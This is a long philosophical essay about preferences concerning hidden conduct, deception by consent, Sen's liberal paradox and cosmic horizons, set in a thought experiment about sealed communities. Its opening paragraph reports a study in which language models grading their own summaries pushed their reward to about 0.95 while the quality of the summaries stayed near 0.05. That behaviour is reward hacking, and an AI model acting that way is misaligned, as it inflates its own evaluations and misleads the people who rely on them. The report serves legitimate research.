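In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) tested a simple version of the box on two small language models that performed tasks and graded their own answers. When the grade served as the reward, one model's reward for writing summaries rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of the summaries stayed near 0.05. Quality reached about 0.20 when the same model's reward came from an outside measure. When the grades did not affect reward, models still overrated their summaries, but by less.

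This supports the prediction about agents whose reward depends on a signal they control, but it does not test Hibbard's design. The training also pushed the models towards high grades step by step, whereas Jonas would be choosing his delusion in advance.

### Fulfilling, removing and preventing a preference

Closing the arenas would fulfil Mara's preference. A drug that made her stop minding would remove it. An upbringing that left a child with no view about deadly combat would prevent the preference from forming. Forgetting does none of these things. If Mara forgot Birch entirely, she would still think that nobody should stage killings for a crowd, and would say so if anyone asked. She would lose a belief about Birch but still have an unfulfilled preference.

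Her descendants could be in the same position. Alder forbids deadly combat and presumably teaches its children why. A child who learns that people should not fight to the death anywhere has a preference that covers Birch, even if she doesn't know it exists. This is a problem for the argument for silence, which is that a grandchild who has never heard of Birch wants nothing from it and so has no complaint. To prevent the preference from forming, Alder would have to teach that such fights are wrong only at home, or say nothing about them, and Mara would have to raise children who did not share her objection.

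Suppose Alder managed this. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, argues that, other things being equal, having no preference is just as good as having a satisfied one, a view he calls antifrustrationism. This gives us a reason to think that the descendants would be no worse off. On a simple scoring, each frustrated preference counts as minus one, and satisfied or absent preferences count as zero. A thousand descendants with no opinion about deadly combat would then score zero even with the arenas full, the same score that a thousand who shared Mara's objection would get if the arenas were empty.

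The view is controversial. It implies that a life with a thousand satisfied wishes and one frustrated wish is worse than no life at all. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with future suffering, lists Arrhenius, Ryberg, Danielsson and Holtug among the critics most worth reading.

Even someone who accepts Fehige's view cannot use it to dismiss the founders. Mara's preference exists, and it is about Birch, not her descendants' minds. The fights continue whatever her descendants grow up believing, so her preference counts as minus one. A founder who only wanted his grandchildren to be untroubled would get his wish.

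### When the founders are dead

Once every founder has died and nobody in Alder minds the fights, the score depends on whether the preferences of the dead count. Feinberg's example of the man whose institution collapsed a month before he died suggests that they might. If it had collapsed a month after his funeral instead, he would have been just as unaware of it, and what he worked for would have been just as ruined. If his ignorance did not prevent the collapse from being a loss to him in the first case, it cannot be what prevents it in the second.

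Someone might answer that in the first case there was still a man to suffer the loss. Those who think the dead can be harmed can reply that the loss belongs to the man who spent thirty years on the institution, and that the later collapse determines whether his work succeeded. Like the Success Theory, this reply would apply to Mara only if she had campaigned against the arenas.

If the wishes of the dead never lost any weight, the living might eventually have to run Alder for the benefit of people who died thousands of years earlier. People usually disregard wishes that someone has outgrown, such as a six-year-old's wish for a pony, but Mara never outgrew hers, so it seems too quick to treat her death as a change of mind. Her wish might instead lose its weight gradually over the generations.

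She can decide about the settlement without waiting for an answer, because she is alive when she signs and can prefer that the fights not happen even after her death. The status of the dead matters more to a later government that finds the settlement in its archives and wonders whether it owes her anything.

### Consenting to a false assurance

Jonas can know exactly what he is agreeing to when he agrees to forget. But if he agrees to be given a false assurance, the more he knows about the lie, the less it can reassure him.

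Medical researchers face a similar difficulty when a study requires them to mislead participants. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* describes authorized deception, in which participants agree beforehand that some of what they hear may be false, without learning which parts. The consent form for one study of the stimulant dexamfetamine warned that some information "may be inaccurate". According to the article, authorized deception is compatible with the spirit of informed consent, though not with fully informed consent. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* suggests that researchers could also name the subject of the deception, such as how well the pills work, and promise to be truthful about everything else.

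In Alder, the equivalent would be a clause saying that announcements about Birch may be false. Suppose Jonas thinks there is a 20% chance that Birch will close its arenas, and that Alder's officials would certainly announce a closure. If they would also announce one whenever the arenas stayed open, he learns nothing from the announcement, and his credence that the fights continue stays at 80%. If they would lie only one time in ten when the arenas stayed open, hearing the announcement lowers his credence to about 29%. But he has only a 28% chance of hearing it, and if he hears nothing, he can be certain that the fights continue. On average, his credence is still 80%, as it would be with any other report or rate of lying.

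If his distress is proportional to his credence, false assurances cannot help him on average while he remembers and understands what he agreed to. He would have to forget the arrangement as well, or be wrong about how often the officials lie. In the second case, his consent would rest on a mistake.

Jonas might even end up worse off. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* warns that participants who have authorized a deception may try to guess what is false, and that just knowing about it could make some of them anxious. If he studied every announcement for signs of a lie, he would think about Birch more than before.

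Under Brandeis University's *Deception in Research*, researchers generally may not deceive people who would have refused to take part if they had known everything, and they should explain the deception as soon as feasible. Deceiving Jonas satisfies the first rule because he wants to be deceived, but deceiving Mara does not, because it would stop her from trying to end the fights. A public announcement would reach them both. The second rule cannot apply to Jonas, because explaining the deception would bring back the distress he wanted to avoid.

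In *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research*, the philosopher Steve Clarke argues that deception is incompatible with informed consent, but that some participants can still rationally and autonomously choose to be deceived through what he calls indirect consent. Jonas seems a good candidate for this kind of exception. Unlike research participants, who put up with deception for the sake of the results, he benefits from the deception itself.

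But once he believes the assurance, he cannot change his mind about it. He agreed not to know about fights between willing adults. If Birch began to force people into the arenas, his consent would not cover hiding that from him. Someone he trusted would have to watch Birch and tell him if this happened, and that person could not take part in the forgetting.

### Deciding for the unborn

The descendants cannot consent before they exist. Parents decide many things for their children, including what to tell them and when, because young children cannot judge for themselves. That justification no longer applies once the children grow up, but the founders intend the silence to last for life.

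The founders could instead ask whether their descendants would have agreed if the descendants had known everything. A grandchild like Jonas would be grateful for the silence, but one like Mara would object, and so would one who wanted the truth whatever it was. The founders do not know how many of each there will be, and nobody can ask the descendants about Birch without telling them about it.

Alder could tell a hundred randomly chosen adults in each generation and ask whether they wished they had not found out. This would upset anyone like Jonas, but it would show roughly how the rest of the population would answer. If ninety were sorry to know, Alder would have a reason to keep quiet, but it would still lack the consent of the tenth or so who would have wanted to know.

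A sealed account of the other communities would let each adult decide for herself whether to open it, which would also matter to anyone thinking of leaving. Someone who left it unopened would be giving a kind of authorized consent, because she would know that Alder was keeping something from her and roughly what it was about. For a grandchild like Jonas, knowing even that much might spoil his peace of mind.

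## Whether objections to unseen conduct should count

Mara wants the fights to end, and they continue behind the barrier, but it does not follow that anyone owes her anything. People want strangers to do all sorts of things, such as marry within the faith or support a particular football team, and strangers do nothing wrong by disappointing them. A settlement might therefore be right to ignore Mara's objection, even though the objection is sincere and no barrier can meet it.

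### Distress at bare knowledge

Feinberg thought that a hidden loss could harm a man, but he gave less weight to people's objections to what strangers do in private. In *Offense to Others* (1985), he asks when the criminal law may forbid conduct because it offends people. John Stuart Mill had accepted only harm to others as a reason for limiting liberty. Feinberg added serious offense, which he compared to a nuisance such as noise or a bad smell. Simpson (2018) recounts in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* that Feinberg asks the reader to imagine riding a bus to an important appointment while other passengers eat vomit or mutilate a corpse. They injure nobody, but someone who can't get off the bus can hardly think about anything else.

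Feinberg then weighs the offense against the conduct. Offense counts for more when it is intense, widespread and hard to avoid. The conduct counts for more when it matters a lot to the people doing it, or when they have nowhere less offensive to do it. By this test, Ines has no valid objection once Birch keeps its fights out of her sight.

Jonas suffers from what Feinberg calls profound offense. In a 1986 review of the book, the political scientist Stanley Brubaker explains that "bare knowledge" of an act is enough to cause this offense, so moving the act somewhere else does not help. Feinberg's examples include cannibalism and the desecration of religious icons. Most people who hear of such things feel upset because they think them wrong, not the other way around.

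MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023) quotes Feinberg's dilemma for anyone who would punish unwitnessed, harmless acts. Either the complaint is about the offended person's state of mind, or it tacitly relies on legal moralism, the view that the law may forbid conduct as immoral even if it harms and offends no one. A complaint about a state of mind is weak because the distress comes from a belief that the act is wrong, and Feinberg expects it to fade once the offended person accepts that the act violates nobody's rights. A complaint about the act itself doesn't depend on the distress, but it relies on legal moralism, which liberals, as Feinberg defines them, reject.

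Jonas and Mara are on opposite sides of this dilemma. Jonas's complaint is about his own mind, while Mara's would stand even if she felt nothing, so the offense principle cannot support hers. Simpson quotes the legal philosopher Douglas Husak as saying that people can be harmed without knowing it, but nobody can be offended without feeling offended.

Feinberg makes two exceptions. The first is for people with a personal complaint, such as a widow who learns that researchers have smashed her late husband's face in an experiment, even though she didn't see it. A mother in Alder whose son had moved to Birch and died in the arena might also have a personal complaint. The second is for conduct that people advertise obtrusively, for example with a neon sign, but a barrier would hide the advertising.

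Critics have attacked both sides of the dilemma. Simester and von Hirsch (2002), in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, think that Feinberg makes it too easy to base a complaint on a state of mind. His test does not require the offense to be reasonable, so it could support a ban on begging if enough people were sufficiently irritated by beggars. Simester and von Hirsch would also require a reason why the conduct wrongs someone. A stranger's bright orange tie may irritate a person, but the stranger has no duty to avoid irritating him. Insults do wrong people, and so do couples who force their private lives on everyone in a park. By this standard Jonas has little to complain of, because Birch neither insults him nor forces him to watch.

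Simpson grants that being offended can limit a person's freedom, but objects that regulating offense by law probably encourages people to take offense more readily. A settlement that offered a barrier to any community in sufficient distress might have the same effect.

Brubaker argues that such objections should count. Someone appalled by incest or the mutilation of corpses, he says, will not be moved to hear that liberals by definition cannot act on this feeling, and may take it as a reason to reject liberalism. He also argues against the book using an earlier essay, in which Feinberg held that punishment differs from a mere penalty because it expresses condemnation, and that this function justifies harsh treatment. Deterrence and rehabilitation don't require condemnation. On Brubaker's reading, the purpose of condemnation is to relieve the public's profound offense at crimes that most people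 only hear about, so a state that punishes is already responding to bare knowledge. But most of those crimes have victims. Even if the public's anger may affect how a state punishes an assault, it doesn't follow that anger alone could justify making something a crime.

### Liberty and the number of objectors

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963) that a right to be free of such distress would leave no liberty worth having. In a passage that Brubaker quotes, Hart wrote that people would have only the "liberty to do those things to which no one seriously objects", which is of no use because people need liberty only for what someone objects to.

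The argument gets stronger as the number of communities grows. Suppose each community has a 1% chance of seriously objecting to any given practice, independently of the others. With 100 communities, about 37% of practices draw no serious objection. With 1,000, only about one practice in 23,000 draws none.

Hart's argument shows that distress alone cannot justify a ban, but distress could still count for something. Feinberg took this position against him, arguing that a balancing test could contain the danger to liberty. A critic of Hart can add that the law routinely balances interests without abolishing liberty.

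Balancing has its own problem when one side is very large. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses Bernard Williams's example of a small minority whose mere presence a prejudiced majority finds "very disagreeable", even if they only know about it. Adding up the distress might well favour removing the minority. The utilitarian R. M. Hare replied that such cases are unrealistic, because no actual Nazis had desires intense enough to outweigh the suffering they caused. Chang answers that the desires need not be intense, because at any given strength of feeling, a large enough ratio of persecutors to victims makes the sum favour persecution.

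Hare's reply helps even less in a settlement that covers galaxies, where one community could easily outnumber another by a million to one. If Birch had a million citizens and ending the fights would be as bad for each of them as 100 days' work, a rival population of more than 100 million could outweigh them even if each member minded the fights only as much as one day's work.

A false report that the minority has left could protect it from a majority of people like Jonas, but only refusing to count their wish would protect it from a majority of people like Mara.

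### Prude, Lewd and one copy of a book

Liberty can also conflict with people's preferences even if we ignore how strong those preferences are. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) proved that three conditions cannot all hold together. The first is that the method for ranking states of the world works whatever preferences people have. The second, the weak Pareto principle, is that one state is better than another if everyone prefers it. The third is minimal liberalism, under which at least two people each have some private matter on which their own preference decides.

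Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. They rank the three possible states as follows.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) explains the middle column. Prude would rather read the book himself than leave it to Lewd, because he thinks that is less dangerous. Lewd would enjoy the book but would enjoy corrupting Prude more.

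Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is Lewd's own affair. He would rather read it, so "Lewd reads it" is better than "nobody reads it". Whether Prude reads it or nobody does is Prude's own affair. He would rather not read it, so "nobody reads it" is better than "Prude reads it". But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so by the Pareto principle "Prude reads it" is better than "Lewd reads it". The ranking is therefore circular, and whichever state society picks, another is better.

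The two people don't have to share a book. Suppose that one community, Alder, has slaughterhouses. Another, Birch, thinks slaughterhouses are wrong because it accepts killing only when the victim has agreed to the risk. Each community values its own practice at 1 and loses 3 if the other's practice takes place.

| | Birch holds fights | Birch gives them up |
|---|---|---|
| Alder keeps its slaughterhouses | Alder −2, Birch −2 | Alder 1, Birch −3 |
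| Alder closes them | Alder −3, Birch 1 | Alder 0, Birch 0 |

Each community is better off by 1 if it keeps its own practice, Alder its slaughterhouses and Birch its fights, whatever the other does. If each decides its own affairs, both practices continue and both communities end up at −2, although both would prefer 0. Dividing territory doesn't prevent Sen's conflict, because it gives each community the kind of authority he assumes.

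### Hiding the book

Suppose Lewd reads the book in secret and Prude goes on believing that Lewd never opened it. In Sen's proof, people rank complete states of the world, which include both what Lewd reads and what Prude believes. If Prude has a world-state preference like Mara's, he still ranks this state last when he considers the options beforehand, so the same three comparisons hold and the circle remains. Prude would be content afterwards, but that doesn't affect the result because the proof depends on how he ranks the states.

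If Prude is like Jonas, the circle disappears. Lewd's reading the book in secret is then as good for Prude as nobody reading it, so Prude prefers it to reading the book himself. Lewd still prefers that Prude read it, so the Pareto principle no longer ranks one reading above the other. Society can rank Lewd's secret reading first, no reading second and Prude's reading last. In the same way, if Alder and Birch objected only to knowing about each other's practice, each could keep its own practice, believe that the other had stopped, and score 1.

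According to the website Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung proved that individual rights can conflict with the Pareto principle even when each person can describe the same events differently, an approach some theorists hoped would soften the paradox. Adopting a different idea of freedom may not help either. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom is formally so close to Sen's that it faces a version of the same inconsistency.

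Mariotti and Veneziani (2017), in *The Liberal Ethics of Non-Interference*, start from the principle, inspired by Mill, that society should not penalize a person after a change in her situation that does not affect others. They prove that any rule for social decisions that respects both unanimity and a general version of this principle must be dictatorial, meaning that one person's preferences decide.

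Applying such a principle to Birch requires deciding what counts as affecting others. If an unfulfilled preference counts, the fights affect Mara, but the principle then protects almost nothing, because nearly every act affects someone. If only changes in what people feel or believe count, a secret fight affects nobody outside Birch, but Birch would lose its protection once outsiders learned of the fights. Lewd's right to read can hardly depend on whether Prude finds out. An ideal settlement should therefore be defensible to people who know everything it permits, even if some would be happier not knowing.

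### Refusing to count some preferences

Another response is to leave certain preferences out of the calculation. Robert Goodin calls this laundering preferences, and the best-known version is Ronald Dworkin's. Chang explains it with Dworkin's example of a law school that excludes black students. A white applicant may have a personal preference for the policy, because it improves his own chances of a place, or an external preference for it, because he has contempt for black people. External preferences are about how goods and opportunities go to others. Dworkin would count only personal preferences. Chang adds that a liberal has to exclude external preferences completely, because if they were only discounted, a large enough majority would still prevail.

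Mara's objection is external, so Dworkin would not count it. One of his two main reasons was that counting external preferences amounts to double counting, because a person's success would then depend both on what others need for themselves and on how much they like him or his way of life. Hart replied that ignoring such a preference undercounts the person who has it. Chang thinks the phrase "double counting" begs the question, and Dworkin later said he had meant it as a summary of his argument.

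The other reason concerns political preferences. A Nazi wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied. Utilitarianism rests on weighing everyone's preferences equally, so Dworkin argues that a utilitarian must reject the Nazi's theory and cannot stay neutral about a preference that comes from it. Chang sees no strict contradiction, because a utilitarian can think a theory false and still count its supporters' wishes. But such a utilitarian would partly be tallying opinions, and would sacrifice some people's own interests to satisfy opinions he considers baseless.

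Dworkin also never says what counts as a "good". If getting what one wants counts, Mara's preference is personal, since she wants that good for herself. Chang suggests that Dworkin may have meant only the holder's own sensory or physical experiences. On that reading, Dworkin's filter keeps Ines's complaint and removes Mara's, so a barrier would resolve nearly every objection to unseen conduct that the judge was prepared to count. This would suit a defender of the experience requirement, but the filter would also remove the exile's wish for his children to live.

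John Harsanyi, an economist and a utilitarian, excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy and malice, because he thought utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone and hostile wishes have no claim on it. According to Chang, he also left moral preferences out of social utility and measured it only by personal ones, but he treated concern for other people as personal. Mara's wish therefore counts if she pities the fighters, but not if she thinks that killing as entertainment is wrong for no one's sake in particular.

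The weakness of Harsanyi's approach is that it sorts wishes by motive. Someone who despises the people of Birch and someone who pities them might sign the same petition, and many people feel both. A judge would also have to decide whose concern counts as goodwill, since those who want to close the arenas and those who want to keep them open may both say they care about the fighters.

Julian Blau's test uses only people's rankings, not their motives. He calls a person meddlesome if she opposes someone else's choice on that person's private matter more strongly than she cares about her own. He counts one preference as stronger than another if its gap in the ranking contains the other's. Prude ranks "nobody reads it" first, "Prude reads it" second and "Lewd reads it" last. His preference about Lewd's reading spans first to last, which contains the gap from first to second that concerns his own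 reading. The same is true of Lewd, so both men are meddlesome. When only two people have such rights, Sen's circle arises only if both are meddlesome, and a liberal could suspend the usual rule in those cases.

The remedy fails with three people. Suppose Ann decides between states U and V, Ben between W and X, and Cass between Y and Z. They rank the six states from best to worst as follows.

| | Ranking |
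|---|---|
| Ann | Z, U, X, Y, V, W |
| Ben | V, W, Z, U, X, Y |
| Cass | X, Y, V, W, Z, U |

None of them is meddlesome in Blau's sense. In Ann's ranking, for instance, the two options in her own choice are second and fifth, those in Ben's are third and sixth, and those in Cass's are first and fourth. But the circle returns, because Ann makes U better than V, everyone prefers V to W, Ben makes W better than X, everyone prefers X to Y, Cass makes Y better than Z, and everyone prefers Z to U. A settlement would also have far more than three parties.

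### Rights as bargaining chips and as limits

In 1974, Allan Gibbard proposed a solution that keeps everybody's preferences but lets people waive their rights. In simplified form, a person waives a right when using it would lead others to make choices that leave her with something she likes less. Prude is entitled to leave the book alone, but if he does, Lewd will read it, which Prude thinks is worse than reading it himself. So Prude waives his right and reads the book, and both men prefer this to Lewd's reading it. Chang defends a solution of this type and argues that alienable rights, which people can give up, follow from familiar liberal principles.

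The result is strange for a liberal theory because Prude has to read a book he dislikes, while Lewd, who would enjoy it, goes without. According to the passage quoted by Crooked Timber, Sen considered the outcome illiberal. The two men's preferences also don't show that they have made a deal. Under a deal, Lewd would have to leave the book alone after Prude finished it, and someone would have to enforce this.

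Alder and Birch could both waive their rights and move from −2 to 0. But if Birch then held its fights in secret while Alder kept its promise, Birch would score 1. The barrier that keeps Ines from seeing a fight would also stop Alder from checking that Birch held none. Birch couldn't check the slaughterhouses either, so both have reason to doubt the bargain before they make it.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick treated rights as constraints on social choice, not as a way to rank states of the world. People use their rights as they like, which settles certain features of the world, and society may rank only the options that remain. Once Lewd decides to read and Prude decides not to, there are no options left to rank. People can still make contracts about how they will use their rights, but nobody may impose an outcome on them on the grounds that they would all prefer it.

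This breaks the circle, but both men still prefer a state that they don't reach, and Sen could object that refusing to rank the states does not make the outcome any better. Nozick's approach also can't be applied to Mara's objection without a list of rights. Alder and Birch disagree about whether a person can validly consent to be killed. If so, what happens in the arena is the fighters' business. If not, the fights violate rights, and Mara's objection is not nosy in any troubling way.

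### The opponent of distant slavery

Suppose a third community, Cedar, keeps slaves. Tobias, a citizen of Alder, will never meet them or hear from them, but he wants them freed more than he wants anything for himself. Dworkin would classify this as an external preference. If Tobias objects on moral principle rather than from sympathy, Harsanyi would leave his preference out of social utility. By Blau's test, Tobias may well be meddlesome. Chang makes the related criticism that Dworkin's argument about political preferences would exclude every view based on a theory other than utilitarianism, including egalitarian theories such as John Rawls's. A filter that treats an abolitionist's preference the same as a bigot's seems to leave out the morally important difference between them.

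Defenders of these filters can reply that the case against slavery rests on the slaves' own claims. Their desire to be free is an ordinary personal preference. If each of a thousand slaves loses 100 units and their owners gain 20,000 in total, the losses are 100,000 units against gains of 20,000, even without counting Tobias's objection. In a society with more owners, the gains might exceed the losses, but then the slaves need rights that no total can override. They would not be safe if their freedom depended on finding enough sympathizers abroad. On Feinberg's principles, this is not a case of bare knowledge, because slavery harms the slaves.

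Tobias should welcome this reply. He doesn't think Cedar should free its slaves to please him, and he would think slavery just as wrong if nobody outside Cedar had ever objected. If his wish counted in favor of freeing them, the wishes of outsiders who admired slavery would count against it. His objection is a judgment about what the slaves are owed. The political philosopher Brian Barry, whom Chang cites, remarks that it would be odd for a utilitarian to use another person's judgment about social welfare as an ingredient in his own.

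The reply also weakens the case for a barrier. If Tobias's distress has no weight, sparing him distress is little reason to build one. The slaves have strong claims and few means of pressing them, and a barrier would hide those claims from people who might help. Even if Tobias's preference counts for nothing when preferences are weighed, it may be the only thing that leads anyone in Alder to act.

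The reply does rely on the slaves having claims that someone can identify. Owners might raise slaves from birth to want only to serve. If only preferences count, a judge has very little reason to object to the slavery of people who are content with it. To condemn it, the judge would have to ask what the slaves would want if they had known another life, or what is good for them regardless of what they want. Either question also applies to people who grew up in Birch.

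### Willing fighters

In the slavery case, all the weight that Tobias's preference seemed to have came from the slaves' own claims. If the same is true of the arenas, Mara's objection counts only as much as the fighters' claims do, and the fighters say they have no complaint.

Part of Mara's objection may remain as a doubt about whether the fighters really consent. A man might fight because he owes money, because Birch has taught him since childhood that refusing is shameful, or because he doesn't know that he could leave. If so, he has a claim of his own, as a slave does, and Mara is pointing it out. The fighters' children may have claims too, since they never agreed to lose a parent. Consenting to one fight is also different from consenting to a career of them. If each fight kills one of two equally matched opponents, a fighter has about a 3% chance of surviving five, and Mara could reasonably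 ask whether Birch tells its recruits this.

She might also argue that some rights are not a person's to give away. Mill held that nobody can bind himself to be a slave, because he would be using his freedom to end it. Nozick thought a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery. Mill's reason has some force against the arena, where the loser gives up every later choice. But a fighter only risks this, as a mountaineer does, and a rule strict enough to stop the fighter might also stop the mountaineer. People who agree with Mill also have to explain how a fighter can have a claim against his opponent that he himself firmly rejects.

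Suppose inspectors have answered all these doubts. The fighters are well informed, free to leave and without dependents, and they have refused every offer to do something else. Mara still thinks it wrong to kill people for a crowd's amusement. Her objection no longer rests on anyone's claim, so the reply about slavery doesn't support it. To give it authority over Birch, she would have to defend legal moralism and accept that other communities could use the same principle against Alder. A community of strict believers, for example, might want to ban Alder's music, even though every musician and listener enjoys it.

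She could reply that she is right about killing and they are wrong about music. That may be true, and it is a better argument than how much she minds. But the believers will also say that they are right, and the two sides have no judge they both accept. They agreed to divide the future because they expected such disagreements to last.

Under Gibbard's proposal, her preference would still matter in bargaining. Alder could offer to close its slaughterhouses or pay Birch to stop. Birch would be free to refuse, and if it agreed, somebody would have to cross the barrier periodically to check whether the arenas were empty.

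## How regions could be sealed, and what sealing costs

The expansion of the universe is opening up distances between galaxies that nobody will be able to cross, so a settlement on that scale would have some regions sealed off whether or not anyone wanted it. Barriers that people build are different because an inspector can cross them.

### Out of reach before out of sight

The space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. Cosmologists attribute the acceleration to dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates how far people could ever travel or see if the standard model of cosmology is right. In that model, the distances between groups will eventually double every 12 billion years. Light travels at a constant speed while the gaps ahead of it grow, so in each 12-billion-year period it passes about half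 as many galaxies as in the one before. Because the number keeps halving, light can reach only galaxies within a finite distance, even if it travels forever.

| Distance from Earth today, in light years | What lies within it |
|---|---|
| 8.2 billion | Places that travellers could reach and still send word back from |
| 16.5 billion | Places that a signal sent today could ever reach |
| 46.4 billion | Places whose earliest history is visible from Earth now |
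| 62.9 billion | Places whose earliest history will ever be visible from Earth |

The first row assumes travel at the speed of light. At half that speed, travellers would have to stop within 5.5 billion light years for anyone at home to hear from them again.

About 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, and about three of them move out of reach every year. Gravity holds the Milky Way and 54 neighbouring galaxies together in the Local Group, so these will never separate. Ord calculates that the Local Group will lose contact with everything else in about 150 billion years, and cites earlier estimates of 100 billion and 175 billion.

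A galaxy can stay visible after people lose the power to affect it, because its old light is still arriving. Fewer than 5% of the galaxies people can see today are ones they could ever affect.

Suppose Alder stays on Earth while Birch's founders leave today, at almost the speed of light, for a galaxy 5 billion light years away. According to Ord's equations, the founders arrive in about 6 billion years, Alder sees them arrive about 10 billion years after that, and Alder's last chance to send a message that can reach Birch comes about 20 billion years from now. By then, Alder has seen only the first 2.4 billion years of life in Birch. Light from the next 12 billion years is still on its way. With good enough telescopes, Alder could watch all of it but couldn't do anything about what it saw. For Mara this would be worse than a barrier, and Ines would have to avoid the telescopes.

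Observers in Alder will never see anything that happens in Birch after those 14 billion years. But they never see a final moment, because events close to the cut-off appear to slow down as their light grows dimmer and redder. Ord estimates that after about 2 trillion years, expansion will have stretched even gamma rays to wavelengths longer than the whole region that could ever be visible. Krauss and Scherrer (2007), in *The Return of a Static Universe and the End of Cosmology*, likewise expect everything outside the Local Group to become invisible within the lifetime of the longest-lived stars.

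People living then would see one galaxy surrounded by empty space. Krauss and Scherrer think they would conclude that the universe was static, as most astronomers did around 1900. The thin gas between the stars would block the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, and the stars would have made so much new helium that nobody could easily tell how much had been there at the start. They would find no hint in the sky that other galaxies had ever existed, let alone arenas. But they could still learn about the arenas from an old copy of the settlement terms, so someone like Jonas would be safe only if the archives had also disappeared or the founders had never told their descendants.

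### The limits of a cosmic seal

A cosmic horizon works in both directions, so Alder and Birch lose sight of each other on the same schedule. It therefore can't provide the one-way firewalls of *Stratified Utopia*, which let the outer shells keep watching the Earth. A horizon also wouldn't separate Alder and Birch if they were both in the Local Group, where they would stay within sight and reach of each other for as long as both lasted.

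The seal also comes late, but Birch could plan around it. Ord describes how a civilization could spread unnoticed by delaying visible activity in each galaxy until the light from it could no longer reach observers. If Birch held no fights for its first 14 billion years, no light from a fight would ever reach Alder. Mara would be glad of the delay. But the fights would begin just after Alder had lost its last chance to send help or an offer, and they could then go on for trillions of years. Ord notes that most lives ever lived could fall in this later period, and that isolation might give each region much more liberty in how it is run.

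All these dates depend on dark energy staying constant or nearly so. Ord explains that if it weakened enough for the expansion to stop accelerating, there would be no limit on how many galaxies a traveller could reach, and the seals would never form. Recent evidence on this is mixed. *ΛCDM* (2025) reports evidence for changing dark energy at three to four sigma, based on other data combined with results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which has mapped more than 20 million galaxies. If dark energy were constant, chance alone would produce a result that strong between once in 370 tries and once in 16,000. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, fitted one model to such data and found a 93.8% preference for a future in which dark energy turns negative, which might end with the universe collapsing.

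In June 2026, *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026), an article on Space.com, described research led by Phil Wiseman of the University of Southampton that disputes a November 2025 claim that the expansion is already slowing. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, still treats a collapse as only a remote possibility, though he quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as very convinced that the universe may not be expanding as theory predicts. A collapse would bring separated galaxies back towards each other, so founders who rely on the horizon to keep Birch out of sight are depending on the answer to an unsettled question.

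### Cooperating with places nobody will ever see

Cosmologists generally believe that galaxies continue much the same way beyond all these distances. Some regions may therefore have inhabitants whom people on Earth will never see, hear from or affect. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher on decision theory, argued in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) that people have reason to cooperate with those inhabitants anyway.

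Oesterheld's argument resembles a case in which two copies of one computer program play the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The copies always make the same choice, so each does better by cooperating. Oesterheld reasons that in a large enough universe, some distant beings think about cooperation much as people here do. If a person decides to promote those beings' values as well as her own, her decision is evidence that they are deciding to promote hers.

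Suppose Mara can spend a year either preventing 10 arena deaths nearby or saving 30 forests, which mean nothing to her. Far beyond the horizon, Oren, who loves forests, can either save 10 of them or prevent 30 arena deaths. If the two reason alike, they will both serve their own values or both serve each other's. Mara is in effect choosing between preventing 10 deaths nearby and preventing 30 where she will never hear of them. If distant deaths matter to her as much as near ones, she does three times as well by saving forests. If they matter less than a third as much, she does better by preventing the deaths nearby.

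Jonas and Ines would get nothing from such an exchange, because it would never change what they perceive or believe about arenas. The only reasons anyone could have to take part are a preference about what exists and the pleasure of feeling principled.

Many philosophers reject the argument because they think a person should consider only what her choice will cause, and Mara's choice does not cause Oren's. That dispute is about whether she can influence what happens beyond the horizon, and it leaves open whether she can care about it. The people who find Oesterheld's scheme attractive evidently care, though there are probably few of them.

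### What firewalls are for

Nardo gives the firewalls in *Stratified Utopia* three purposes. The first is to preserve genre. People in the inner shells want a recognizably human life, not a science-fiction one, and news of the outer shells would spoil it. The second is to preserve meaning, since a person who knew what was happening to whole galaxies might find it hard to care about ordinary things. The third is to prevent interference. Beings in distant galaxies might offer trades, present arguments or merely announce that they exist, and any of these could change what people in the inner shells value.

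A barrier can protect genre, meaning and independence, because all three concern what life is like inside it or what influences reach the people there. If the outer shells turned out to be empty and life in the inner shells went on exactly as before, all three would be just as secure, but Mara would no longer have anything to object to.

The third purpose also works against her. She can change Birch only by offering trades and presenting arguments, and Nardo counts both as interference when they come from outside. His firewalls stop information that travels inwards, so someone in an inner shell who guessed that Birch existed could still broadcast an offer, but would never hear the answer.

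### Hiding information between communities

The economist Richard Langlois makes a broader case for barriers in *Modularity, Identity, and the Constitutional Diagonal* (2022), which applies the idea of modular computer design to society. Each part of a modular computer hides its inner workings and deals with the rest through a common interface, so engineers can change one part without upsetting the others. In society, property rights keep each owner's activities within bounds, and pollution is a leak of matter or energy from one module into another. Information can also leak, causing harms that economists call moralisms. For example, a person may be outraged to learn that a stranger miles away has sold a kidney or charged hurricane victims an exorbitant price for a generator.

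Langlois argues against giving the offended a right to stop such conduct, because nobody can measure their harm reliably and compensation would encourage people to invent grievances. He observes that people reduce the harm themselves by sorting into like-minded groups, where they encounter less that offends them. He cites a finding that segregation by political party across American counties rose by 26% between 1980 and 2000.

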